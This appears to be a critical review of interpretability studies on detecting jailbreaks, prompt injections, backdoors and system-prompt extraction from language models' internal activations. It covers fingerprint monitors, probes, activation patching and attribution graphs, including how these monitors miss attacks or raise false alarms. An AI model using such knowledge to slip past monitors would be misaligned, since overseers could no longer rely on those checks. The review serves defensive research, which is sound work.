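Min and colleagues report better backdoor figures, 95.8% for Llama-3 and 98.7% for Qwen2.5-14B, because they exclude one backdoored model of each kind. The monitor missed 77% of triggered prompts in the excluded Llama-3 model and 77.5% in the excluded Qwen model. Min and colleagues explain that the Llama-3 model produced its backdoor behaviour even on clean prompts, so there was little difference to detect, and they exclude the Qwen model on the same grounds. This is a fair reason to leave both out of an analysis of depth, but the failures belong in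 any estimate of how well the defence works, because a defender who calibrates the monitor on such a model would treat the backdoor behaviour as normal.

The average false-alarm rate was above the 10% target for every model and type of attack, although three backdoored versions of Llama-3 were at or below it. The averages were 12.5% to 15.7% for the backdoored models, 13% to 22% in the jailbreak tests and 13% to 19% in the injection tests. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but random error alone should sometimes give averages below 10%. A likely contributor is that the leave-one-out step, as they describe it, refits only the covariance. The calibration prompts still helped set each unit's mean and standard deviation, so they look slightly more typical than new prompts.

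The table shows that the monitor flagged between 27% and 92% of plain harmful requests, which contain no persona, suffix or other adversarial framing. In Qwen2.5-14B, adding an optimised suffix raised the rate only from 92% to 99%. Much of what looks like jailbreak detection in this model may therefore be a response to the topic, or to any request that differs from the 200 calibration prompts.

Ordinary changes in the type of text can affect the monitor. Min and colleagues found that calibration on general instructions does not carry over to emails or coding questions, so they calibrated separately for each. Within each setting, they used a strong design, comparing the same email or coding question with and without an injection. They also showed that longer injections tended to raise the score less than shorter ones, so length alone is unlikely to explain the increase. But their sample injections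 carry a conspicuous label that marks them as instructions to the assistant. Testing harmless sentences with the same kind of label would show how much of the perfect detection rate depends on it.

An attack can even lower the score instead of raising it. In one of the paper's examples, injecting malicious code into a coding question lowered the Llama-3 score from 4.24 to 3.65, well below the threshold of 5.57.

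### The three proposed depth bands

Min and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks stand out most in early layers, injections in middle layers and backdoors in later ones. For the persona and gibberish jailbreaks, the largest deviations were at layers 0 to 5. Deviations peaked at layers 3 to 12 for softer role-play and at layers 12 to 23 for plain harmful requests. The early peak makes sense for a gibberish suffix, because its tokens are unusual even before the model has processed the request's meaning.

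Among the 56 backdoored models, the layer that best separated triggered from clean prompts was in the first third of the model in 3 cases, the middle third in 19 and the last third in 34. But among the 14 Llama-3 models, it was in the middle third in 7 cases and the last third in only 4. Backdoors therefore tend to be most visible in later layers, but a defender can't rely on this to choose which layer to monitor.

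The evidence that injections cause the largest deviations in the middle layers is less convincing. Deviations for injected code peaked around the middle in most cases, but for injected text, they were largest in late layers in four of the eight combinations of model and setting. In Llama-3, the largest deviation was at layer 9 for emails and layer 26 for coding questions, although both prompts contained the same kind of attack. In Qwen2.5-14B, it was at layer 41 for emails and layer 47, the last one, for coding questions.

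Min and colleagues also used different statistics to identify the bands. They located backdoors by how well each layer separated the two groups, but ranked layers for jailbreaks and injections by how far the score shifted. A layer can have a large average shift and still separate prompts poorly if its score varies a lot. Applying one statistic to all three threats, in the same model and with the same surrounding text, would be a much better test of the claim.

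### Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics

The fingerprint has no built-in notion of harm. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, instead trained a detector on labelled harmful and harmless prompts. At each layer, they used linear discriminant analysis to find the direction that best separates the two groups:

v(l) ∝ S(l)⁻¹ (μ_harmful(l) − μ_harmless(l))

The two μ terms are each group's average hidden state, and S(l) describes how much prompts vary within the groups. A prompt's score at layer l is the cosine similarity between its last-token hidden state and v(l).

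The HERALD detector reduces the scores from all layers to seven features: the final score, the mean score, the rise from first to last layer, the average curvature, the share of steps that go up, the first layer at which the score crosses a threshold, and the score at that layer. A small neural network then classifies the prompt from these features.

Mohammad and Bayazıt report that the score rises steadily with depth for harmful prompts and stays near zero for harmless ones. The proposition they present to explain this is circular, because one of its assumptions is that the average score of harmful prompts increases with depth while that of harmless prompts stays bounded. In an appendix, they acknowledge a reviewer's objection to this and offer a more formal version, which assumes instead that the two groups become easier to separate with depth. They measure separation as the squared gap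 between the group averages, divided by the variance within the groups.

The rise does not follow from this assumption either. If the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.3 while the variance falls from 0.04 to 0.01, the separation still increases from 4 to 9. The steady rise is an observation from a sample of 500 harmful and harmless prompts, not a consequence of the theory.

### How much the trajectory adds

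HERALD had an average F1 of 84.7 to 89.3 across eight benchmarks, depending on the model. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are truly harmful with the share of harmful prompts that get flagged. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 averaged 87.8. Mohammad and Bayazıt write that HERALD beat every safety classifier on the jailbreak benchmark WildJailbreak with all four models, but their table shows this only for OLMo2-7B. HERALD scored 98.4 with that model, compared with 96.9 for the best classifier, and between 92.1 and 95.8 with the other three.

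WildJailbreak also shares source material with the training data. On 412 prompts chosen to be unlike the training data, OLMo2-7B scored 95.7, and its lead over the best classifier fell from 1.5 points to 0.9.

To find out whether the path through the layers matters, Mohammad and Bayazıt compared the full detector with simpler versions:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
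| Random direction at each layer | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Last layer only | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| All layers, seven features | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Using the trajectory improves on the best single layer by only 0.8 to 1.3 points, which is close to the size of the inconsistencies in the results. Two rows of another table appear to describe the same detector, which uses every feature except the threshold crossing, yet their scores differ by 0.7 points. Random directions also perform well, which suggests that the two groups differ in so many ways that almost any direction picks up some of the difference, including differences in style or length that have nothing to do with harm.

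In Llama 3.1 8B, the onset layer, where the score first crosses the threshold, averaged 7.4 for jailbreaks, 14.2 for direct harmful requests and 19.4 for social stereotypes. The early onset for jailbreaks agrees with the fingerprinting result but fits poorly with Mohammad and Bayazıt's explanation that jailbreaks hide their intent at first and reveal it gradually. If this disguise delayed recognition, the onset should be later than for direct requests. Their explanation also confuses position in the text with depth in the model. The last token can attend to the entire prompt at every layer, so a request that is revealed gradually in the text does not have to take more layers to detect. Perhaps the detector responds to the distinctive style of jailbreaks before their content.

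### A signal that rises and then falls

Hoffend (2025) found a different pattern in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, and described it in a forum post. The experiment used 300 sets of three prompts: a base prompt, a harmful or jailbreak variant, and a harmless paraphrase of the base. At each layer, the score was:

cosine distance(base, variant) − cosine distance(base, paraphrase)

For ordinary harmful requests, the score grew until about layer 75 and then fell by 6% to 13%. For jailbreaks, it peaked near layer 66 and then fell by 51%. Hoffend suggests that the model may register the attack in the middle layers and override this signal later, but also lists other explanations, including the unusual formatting of jailbreaks.

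In the only published jailbreak set, the base prompt asks how to break into a car, and the variant asks the same question after a fake system message. Both prompts contain the same harmful request, so the score measures the effect of the fake message rather than recognition of harm. In the other categories, the base prompt is a harmless question, so the score measures something different.

If the remaining jailbreak sets follow the same pattern, one possible explanation for the late fall is that the last layers prepare the next word of the answer. When a model is about to respond to two prompts in the same way, for example by refusing both, their hidden states may become more similar. A harmless question and a harmful one usually need different answers, which would keep their hidden states apart through the last layer.

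The score could also fall because the distance to the paraphrase grows. If that distance rises from 0.1 to 0.25 while the distance to the variant stays at 0.4, the score halves from 0.3 to 0.15. Plotting the two distances separately would show whether this happens. Hoffend also proposes the most useful missing control, putting a similar fake system message before a harmless question, such as how to bake bread.

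### The gap between recognition and enforcement

Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, a paper at USENIX Security 2026, make a broader case that models can register a harmful prompt internally and still comply. They call this the recognition–enforcement gap. They trained a small neural network, or probe, at each layer to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the last token's hidden state. In Qwen3-4B, the probes did poorly on the embedding but separated the groups well from the first layer onwards. (The poor start is expected if the prompts end in the same token.)

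Liu and colleagues disguised harmful prompts, for example as fiction or role-play. Disguises that changed the meaning of the prompt reduced refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%. In Qwen3-4B, probes on early layers detected prompts with a fictional introduction, while probes on the final layers mostly missed them. They conclude that later layers override safety signals present in earlier ones.

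The evidence for a gap is suggestive, but the training data weakens it. The harmful examples were captions of explicit images, and the harmless ones were home scenes written by a language model. A probe could learn to recognise sexual vocabulary, or one source's writing style, without learning anything about requests the model should refuse. Such a probe would keep working when someone adds a fictional introduction, because the explicit words are still there. On a more varied set of labelled prompts, the combined detector's AUC was between 0.60 and 0.78, while an ordinary text classifier reached 0.84.

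It is also unclear why the late probes fail. They were trained on undisguised captions, so they may fail because the relevant information has moved to other directions in the hidden state. Training new probes on disguised prompts would show whether the hidden state still contains it. Liu and colleagues caution that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

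They also measured the cosine similarity between a harmful prompt and its disguised version at each layer. For role-play and similar disguises in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity stayed fairly stable through the middle layers and dropped below 0.6 after layer 25. They interpreted this drop as the point where the model abandons its refusal. But if the model refuses one version and answers the other, the final states must lead to different first words, so some late difference is expected no matter where the decision was made.

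This result is close to the reverse of Hoffend's. In the car example, Hoffend also compared a request with a disguised version of itself, but the jailbreak score fell in the last layers, which would normally mean that the two became more alike. Liu and colleagues found that they became less alike. Both results have been taken as signs of a late override. Since that explanation fits opposite patterns equally well, it needs a stricter test, such as comparing jailbreaks that succeed with similar ones that fail.

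### Inside one attention step

Attacks can also differ from instructions at a finer scale than whole layers. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, studied attempts to make a model reveal its hidden system prompt. In their experiments, the system prompt included an instruction not to disclose it, and the attacker's question came afterwards. For three models, they compared how the tokens of the question and those of the defensive instruction fared at four stages of attention, by default in the last layer. At each stage, the gap was:

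Δ = (X_question − X_defence) / (X_question + X_defence)

X is the average size of the quantity at that stage. In successful attacks, the gap was close to zero for the hidden states and small for the keys, the vectors that attention compares with its query. It became clear in the logits, the results of that comparison. It grew sharply after the softmax, which turns logits into attention weights by exponentiating them and scaling them to sum to one.

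The exponential in the softmax can turn a modest advantage into a large one. If two tokens have logits of 3 and 5, dividing each logit by their sum gives weights that differ by 0.25. The softmax gives the second token 7.4 times as much attention as the first, so their weights differ by 0.76.

But gap sizes at different stages are not comparable. Adding 10 to both logits would shrink their gap to 0.07 without changing the attention weights. A gap near zero in the hidden states is also weak evidence that the difference starts later, because it compares only their average size, and vectors of the same length can point in different directions. Attention computes the keys from the hidden states, so apart from the effect of position, any advantage of the question's tokens must already be present in the directions of their hidden states.

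Position may also matter, because the attacker's question is closer to the answer than the defensive instruction is. Putting a harmless question in the same place would show how much attention the model normally gives to the latest message. But Yang and colleagues found that successful attacks drew more attention away from the defensive instruction than failed ones did, which position alone does not explain. Their analysis is best understood as describing how attention magnifies an existing difference, not as evidence that attacks first become visible at the softmax.

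### Why the studies disagree about depth

The studies report very different depths for jailbreaks and other harmful prompts:

| Study | Prompts compared | Score | Reported depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Persona and gibberish jailbreaks with ordinary instructions | Scaled change between layers, no attack labels | Largest at layers 0 to 5, in models with 28 to 48 layers |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Jailbreaks with harmless prompts | Trained direction at each layer | Crosses a threshold at about layer 7 of 32 |
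| Liu and colleagues | Explicit captions with home scenes | Trained probe at each layer | Clear from layer 1 of 36 |
| Hoffend | Jailbreaks with base prompts | Cosine distance, minus that of a paraphrase | Peaks near layer 66 of 80 |

Some of these results only appear to disagree, because a signal can start at one depth and peak at another. A score could cross a threshold at layer 7 and keep growing until layer 30. Fay and colleagues found a crossing near layer 12 in Mistral and a change in dispersion around layer 16, which are different quantities again.

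Training on labels also makes a large difference. Min and colleagues compared their unsupervised fingerprint monitor with LLMScan, a supervised detector, on the same plain harmful requests in Llama-3. Their monitor had an AUC of 0.65, while LLMScan had 0.99, so the harmful content was evidently detectable from the model's internal computation.

The layer where an attack appears strongest can depend on whether the shift it causes is measured relative to the normal variation at each layer. Suppose an attack shifts the hidden state by 0.2 at layer 3, where clean prompts typically vary by 0.05, and by 2 at layer 30, where they vary by 1. The raw shift is ten times larger at layer 30, but relative to normal variation, the shift is twice as large at layer 3.

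The score along a trained direction can stay high while the distance between two hidden states falls. If a plain harmful request and its disguised version both score 0.4 on a harm direction in the last layer, a detector will flag both, even if their hidden states are nearly identical. The steady rise that Mohammad and Bayazıt report and the late fall that Hoffend reports could therefore occur in the same model.

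The remaining differences in depth come from the attacks, the models and the surrounding text. A gibberish suffix is unusual as text, while a backdoor trigger can be an ordinary phrase whose effect depends on altered weights. Even between two sizes of Qwen2.5, the same injections into emails caused the largest shift at layer 16 of 28 in the smaller model and layer 41 of 48 in the larger one.

Distribution shift, meaning any difference between new prompts and those used for calibration or training, affects all of these scores. The best way to separate it from a response to attacks would be to compare harmful and harmless requests, each with and without jailbreak formatting, in four groups that otherwise match, computing every score at every layer of the same model. A signal specific to harmful jailbreaks would have to exceed the separate effects of harmful content and unusual formatting. Testing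 whether such a signal influences the answer would require changing activations or bypassing layers.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector that does well on a balanced test can be nearly useless as an alarm when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is adversarial, and a monitor catches every attack but also flags 15% of clean prompts, which is within the range that Min and colleagues measured. Among 100,000 prompts:

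- 100 are adversarial, and the monitor flags all of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and the monitor flags 14,985 of them.

Only 100 of the 15,085 alarms are real, or about 0.7%. A higher detection rate cannot raise this share, because the monitor already catches every adversarial input. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Two hundred clean prompts are too few to set a threshold for that rate reliably, since on average only 0.2 of them would exceed it.

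HERALD flagged an average of 1.1% to 1.4% of prompts across seven benchmarks of harmless prompts. If 1 in 1,000 prompts were harmful and HERALD caught all of them, a false-alarm rate of 1.2% would mean that about 8% of alarms were real. But many of these benchmarks consist of maths problems, code or exam questions, which are easy to tell apart from harmful requests, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in a real chat service.

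An attacker who knows how a detector works can also try to keep its score low, so tests on fixed attacks probably overstate how well these methods would work in practice.

Min and colleagues propose that the system decline to answer whenever the monitor raises an alarm. At a 15% false-alarm rate, it would turn away about one in seven ordinary prompts, which few services could accept. The fingerprint would make more sense as a first filter, since it adds less than 0.1% to the computation needed to run the model. LLMScan needs 65 to 113 extra runs of the model per prompt. Applying it only to flagged prompts would avoid about 85% of those extra runs, but it would miss any attack that the first filter let through.

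## Experiments that change activations inside the model

Suppose an attention head at layer 8 responds to an injected instruction by adding 2 to unit 5 and 3 to unit 900, and that later layers use only unit 900. Both units then carry the same information about the prompt through the residual stream. Across many prompts, unit 5 at layer 10 predicts unit 900 at layer 20 almost perfectly, so every dependence measure gives a high score. But resetting unit 5 to its clean value at layer 10 barely changes unit 900 or the model's answer.

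An experiment that changes unit 5 has to measure the effect on other units or, better, on the model's answer. Measuring unit 5 again at layer 20 would not help, because the residual addition carries the change forward to that layer.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
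2. Run it on the altered prompt and measure the output, for example the loss.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved clean version. Later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure the output again and calculate how much of the damage the patch repaired:

recovery = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered) × 100%

The smallest GPT-2 has an average loss of 3.92 on clean text and 8.57 when random tokens replace 30% of the text. If patching one head lowered the loss to 8.10, the recovery would be (8.10 − 8.57) / (3.92 − 8.57), or about 10%. A patch that makes the output worse has a negative recovery.

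The recoveries from separate patches do not always add up. If two heads carry the same content, patching either may recover 10%, and patching both may still recover only 10%. If a later layer needs both heads, patching either alone may recover nothing. Patching the hidden states at every position in any one layer completely restores the clean predictions, because later layers compute only from those states. Full recovery from this patch therefore can't show where the damage arose.

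Patching a clean activation into an altered run tests whether that activation is enough to repair the output, while patching in the other direction tests whether the altered activation is enough to cause the damage.

Both versions of activation patching need prompts that match position by position. To build such a pair for a prompt injection, one could replace the injected sentence with a harmless one that has the same number of tokens.

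### Copying heads in GPT-2

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan and colleagues patched the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2, one at a time. They corrupted the inputs at a 30% level, using only random tokens and shuffled tokens because both keep the number of tokens fixed.

Chan and colleagues gave each head several scores to find out which kinds of heads help most when restored. The copying score measures how strongly a head promotes the token it attends to. They passed 5,000 token embeddings through the head's value and output matrices and converted the results directly into predictions. The score is the share of tokens that rank among the top five predictions from their own embeddings. The induction score measures how much a head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence.

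The table shows how two of these scores correlate with the patching results and with the change in attention entropy, which describes how evenly a head spreads its attention. In each cell, the first number is for random tokens and the second for shuffled tokens.

| Head score | Change in attention entropy | Recovery of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.57 / 0.61 | −0.15 / −0.02 |
| Copying | 0.13 / 0.25 | 0.74 / 0.60 |

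Heads with high induction scores tend to spread their attention more evenly after corruption, but restoring them does not help more than restoring other heads. Heads with high copying scores show only a weak tendency to change their attention, yet restoring them helps most. The size of an internal change is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the output, so a study that looks for the layer where an attack causes the largest shift may not find the layer that affects the output most.

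A head may have more influence because of its layer or because its weights are larger. Chan and colleagues therefore averaged the results for each head and controlled for its layer and the size of its value and output matrices. The partial rank correlation between copying score and recovery of loss was still 0.733 for random tokens and 0.505 for shuffled tokens.

They do not claim this proves that copying causes the recovery. They intervened on each head by patching it, but did not change how much it copies. Heads that copy may also be more influential in general, in ways that the size of their weights doesn't capture. The confidence intervals, 0.62 to 0.82 and 0.36 to 0.64, account only for variation from the choice of heads, not for variation across texts, random seeds or models.

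The patch may also be biased toward copying heads because their clean outputs contain the original words. Restoring such a head puts back some of the missing text, which shows that the head can carry that text, but not that the damage began there.

Recovery probably also has a ceiling of 55%, because the loss seems to include the random tokens themselves, so even a perfect repair could lower it only to about 6.0. This shouldn't matter much for the correlations, which depend on how the heads rank.

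### Moving a hidden state off its path

Patching uses states that the model produced on a real prompt. Fernando and Guitchounts instead moved the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B to artificial positions and observed whether it returned to its usual path.

They first found the two directions in which hidden states varied most across their passages and readings. They then laid out a grid of points, typically 10 by 10, in the plane of these two directions. Finally, they ran the model on one sentence, a quotation from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and replaced the state entering a chosen layer with one of the grid points.

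States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards the normal path. States moved at layer 0 followed highly variable paths and often ended up far away, and this effect was even stronger at layer 31. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the model may correct its own errors.

The results at the first and last layers are weak evidence about self-correction. Fernando and Guitchounts call layer 31 the penultimate layer, but they number the layers from 0, so it is the last of the model's 32. Only one more reading follows it, so the displaced state has almost no opportunity to return. The description suggests that they used the same grid of displacements at every layer. Hidden states are much shorter at layer 0, so the displacements there would have been far larger relative to the state.

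The return at the middle layers is also hard to interpret. A grid point specifies only two of 4,096 directions, and the reconstruction sets the rest to their average, so the replacement erases most of what the state contained about the sentence. The two directions are computed from all depths together, so they probably reflect mainly how far a state has progressed through the model. A state could therefore return to the normal path in this plane without recovering what it contained about the sentence.

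Fernando and Guitchounts caution that such large moves may not show how the model responds to subtler changes. They suggest adding noise or swapping activations between prompts. It would also help to make every displacement the same fraction of the state's length and to measure the return in all 4,096 dimensions.

### Why an adversarial signal could survive

Even if middle layers pull displaced states back, they may not erase an adversarial signal. A displacement happens once, while an injected sentence stays in the prompt, where attention can read it again at every later layer. The path a state returns to also depends on the prompt. If the prompt is poisoned, the state would return to the poisoned path, so self-correction could help the attack persist.

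One could test this with a poisoned prompt and a harmless version of equal length:

1. At layer 15, replace the last token's hidden state in the poisoned run with the one from the harmless run.
2. Check whether it moves back towards the original poisoned state over the next ten layers.
3. Repeat the experiment, but stop the last token from attending to the injected sentence, and to any later tokens that may have absorbed it, from layer 15 onwards.

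If the state moves back only in the first version, attention is reintroducing the signal. Correcting the state at only one layer would then be a poor defence.

A signal can also survive because it is small. The layers may correct large deviations in the main directions of variation but leave a slight shift in another direction uncorrected. That shift may be enough to change the first word of the answer from a refusal to agreement.

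### Bypassing layers that react to jailbreaks

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, tried to stop jailbreaks by making the model skip layers. When the model skips a layer, the hidden state passes to the next one unchanged.

The system chooses which layers to skip using a separate classifier for each layer, trained on activations from labelled jailbreak and benign prompts. Tensor decomposition first reduces each prompt's activations at each layer to 20 numbers, which the classifier takes as input. For a new prompt, each classifier estimates the probability that it is a jailbreak, and the system skips every layer where that probability exceeds 0.7.

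The defence was tested on an "abliterated" version of Llama 3.1 8B, one with its safety behaviour removed. An ordinary model's built-in refusals would have made it hard to tell what the bypass contributed. The test set had 100 jailbreak and 100 benign prompts.

| What the system skips | Jailbreaks blocked | Benign prompts answered properly |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 78 | 94 |
| Attention only | 61 | 92 |

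Kadali and Papalexakis also counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent text as a successful defence, so a "blocked" jailbreak was not necessarily refused. The figure of 78 does not separate these cases from sensible answers. Skipping many layers would damage almost any answer. Skipping whole layers removes more of the computation than skipping only their attention, so this damage could also explain why it blocked more jailbreaks.

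The 94 benign prompts do not rule this out. If the classifiers rarely exceed 0.7 on benign prompts, the system skips few or no layers for them, so the figure may mostly reflect a low false-alarm rate. A control would be to skip the same number of randomly chosen layers on the jailbreak prompts. If that also blocked about 78, the selected layers would have no special role. The results also lack a run without any bypass, so some of the jailbreaks might have failed anyway.

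Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through tried to make the model adopt a persona or role. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that some attacks spread their influence over many layers without exceeding the threshold at any of them. They did not test optimised attacks such as gibberish suffixes, and their training and test jailbreaks come from the same public collection, so the defence might do worse on unfamiliar attacks.

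The paper also warns that a layer that separates jailbreaks from benign prompts does not necessarily cause the jailbreak. Its experiment shows that disrupting the model at such layers often stops harmful answers. Without the random control, the experiment does not show that those layers caused the harmful answers.

### Linear and non-linear probes

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, compared linear and non-linear methods on the same activations, so their study is directly relevant to whether non-linear structure matters. They collected 10,800 prompts, consisting of 300 harmful requests in plain form and with each of 35 attack methods applied. They then trained probes on the activations at each prompt's last token to predict whether the model would give a harmful answer.

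The linear probe was a logistic regression, and the main non-linear probe was an MLP with one hidden layer of eight units. Both took the hidden state averaged over all layers as input. The table shows their accuracy in per cent, first on new prompts with attacks seen in training and then on attacks left out of training.

| Model | Familiar, linear | Familiar, MLP | Unseen, linear | Unseen, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
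| Gemma 7B | 77 | 75 | 47 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 | 86 | 62 | 55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83 | 81 | 64 | 55 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 87 | 79 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81 | 81 | 41 | 51 |

The MLP was no more accurate than the linear probe on familiar attacks in any model. On unseen attacks, both averaged just under 60%. In the 2024 version of the study, by Kirch, Field and Casper, the linear probe scored 93% on familiar attacks at one layer of Gemma 7B, and the MLP scored 87%.

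Kirch and colleagues take the probes' poor transfer to unfamiliar attack methods as evidence that different attacks exploit different features. A simpler explanation is that the probes identify the attack method. Methods vary greatly in how often they succeed. If half the prompts use a method that works 90% of the time and half use one that works 10% of the time, identifying the method is enough to predict the outcome with 90% accuracy. This would not help with an unfamiliar method, even if that method affected the model in the same way. Testing whether a probe can distinguish successful from failed prompts within a single method would separate the two explanations.

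The probes differed more when Kirch and colleagues used them to change activations. In the defensive version, the researchers shifted the hidden state at every token in the middle layer towards values for which the probe predicts a failed jailbreak. For the linear probe, they subtracted a fixed multiple of its weight vector. For the MLP probe, they moved the hidden state along the gradient of the probe's output in several steps, until the output approached a target. They chose settings that left the models' scores on a general knowledge test nearly unchanged.

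Without any intervention, the five models complied with an average of 21.0% of 100 plain harmful requests. The linear intervention reduced this to 15.2% and the MLP intervention to 4.8%. Fine-tuning the models on the same data reduced it to 11.8%. The MLP intervention also did better than the linear one when applied at early or late layers.

But the order reversed with probes trained on the middle layer alone instead of the average over layers. The linear intervention then reduced compliance to 13.2%, and the MLP intervention only to 16.2%. This difference is small compared with the variation between models, and these settings did not have to preserve general knowledge. Still, if the relevant features were clearly non-linear, the MLP intervention should have reduced compliance more.

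The MLP and linear interventions also differ in a way unrelated to non-linearity. The MLP intervention adapts to each token and continues until the probe's output changes, while the linear intervention shifts every token by the same amount. A fairer comparison would give the linear probe the same target, adjust its shift for each token, and limit both interventions to the same total displacement. Until someone runs that comparison, these results are only tentative evidence that non-linear structure matters for jailbreaks, and the probes' accuracy does not support that claim.

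### Tracing a jailbreak through features

All these experiments choose a unit, head, layer or direction in advance. Attribution graphs instead try to map the steps by which a model reaches an answer. *Circuit Tracing* introduces the method and describes a replacement model in which more interpretable components imitate the MLPs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

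The replacement model has 30 million features. Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as a place or a type of request. For a single prompt, the graph shows how strongly each active feature influences the others and the next word. Error nodes represent whatever the features don't reproduce. The method keeps the original model's attention patterns fixed.

In one case study, the user hid the name of a weapon in the initial letters of an innocent phrase and asked how to make one. The model wrote the name, began to answer, and refused only in the next sentence. The graphs suggest this sequence:

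1. Separate groups of features each promoted some of the letters. Together they produced the word, but the model did not represent its meaning beforehand.
2. Once the word was in the answer, features for the weapon became active. The model did not connect them with the request for instructions, and features for harmful requests stayed weak.
3. The model then restated the request in its own words, which activated features for making the weapon and, through them, features for harmful requests.
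4. By then it was in the middle of a sentence and mostly continued it. The refusal came at the start of the next one.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the second step in the original model. When they activated a feature for making the weapon as soon as the word appeared, the features for harmful requests became active and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features that respond to the weapon in general had much less effect, raising the probability of refusal to 6% at most. This comparison makes it less likely that any strong disturbance would have caused a refusal.

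In this case, the model recognised the harmful request only after writing part of the answer. Just before the answer began, two features related to harmful requests were active at only about 2% of their level for the undisguised request, so a study or detector that looks for recognition of harm at the prompt's last token might find very little. Liu and colleagues propose a different mechanism for other jailbreaks, in which the model recognises the request but later layers override that recognition.

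### What attribution graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The jailbreak graph could not show why the model didn't refuse earlier, because it includes only active features, and explaining the delay requires knowing why certain features stayed inactive.

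The graph also does not explain attention patterns, which it treats as fixed. When Lindsey and colleagues switched off the features that mark a new sentence but kept attention fixed, the model still refused. When they let attention change in response, the model continued to comply. An important part of the mechanism therefore works through attention.

A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined a similar jailbreak attempt, in which the user spelled out the weapon's name letter by letter and the model refused. The graph contained no features specific to making the weapon. This suggested that the model would also refuse a harmless question that spelled the name the same way, and it did refuse when asked how to detect the weapon. Tracing the refusal further back led mostly to error nodes, so its cause remains unknown.

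Zenity Labs reports figures for this kind of gap in a graph of a refusal by the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. The graph had a completeness score of 0.83, meaning that 83% of the direct influence on its nodes, weighted by importance, came from features or input tokens rather than error nodes. But its replacement score was 0.33, meaning that only about a third of the influence from the prompt to the answer ran entirely through features. The replacement score is lower because a path with even one error node doesn't count towards it. If each step has an 83% chance of avoiding error nodes, a six-step path has about a 33% chance of avoiding them at every step.

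### Newer methods in 2026

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trace influence through pieces of the model's weights instead of features of its activations. They object that a replacement model computes differently from the original, so an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

One method splits each weight matrix into many simple matrices that add up to the original, searching for a split in which each input needs as few of them as possible. Removing the unneeded matrices should leave the output unchanged, even if an adversary chooses which of them to remove. This is a stricter test than removing them all at once, when errors in several of them could cancel out.

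The method also covers attention, including computations spread over several heads, which would address a major gap in the jailbreak study. So far, Bushnaq and colleagues have applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Their detailed examples are about pronouns and closing brackets. A model this small is unlikely to have anything like the refusal behaviour that jailbreaks target.

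*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) explains one successful jailbreak at a time, which makes sense if different attacks work differently. Its method, LOCA, searches for the smallest set of interpretable changes to the model's activations that makes the model refuse. The paper tests LOCA on chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. However, a change that restores refusal may not reverse what the jailbreak did. It might instead strengthen a general tendency to refuse, which could work on almost any prompt. A useful check would be to make the opposite changes on the original harmful request and see whether the model then complies.
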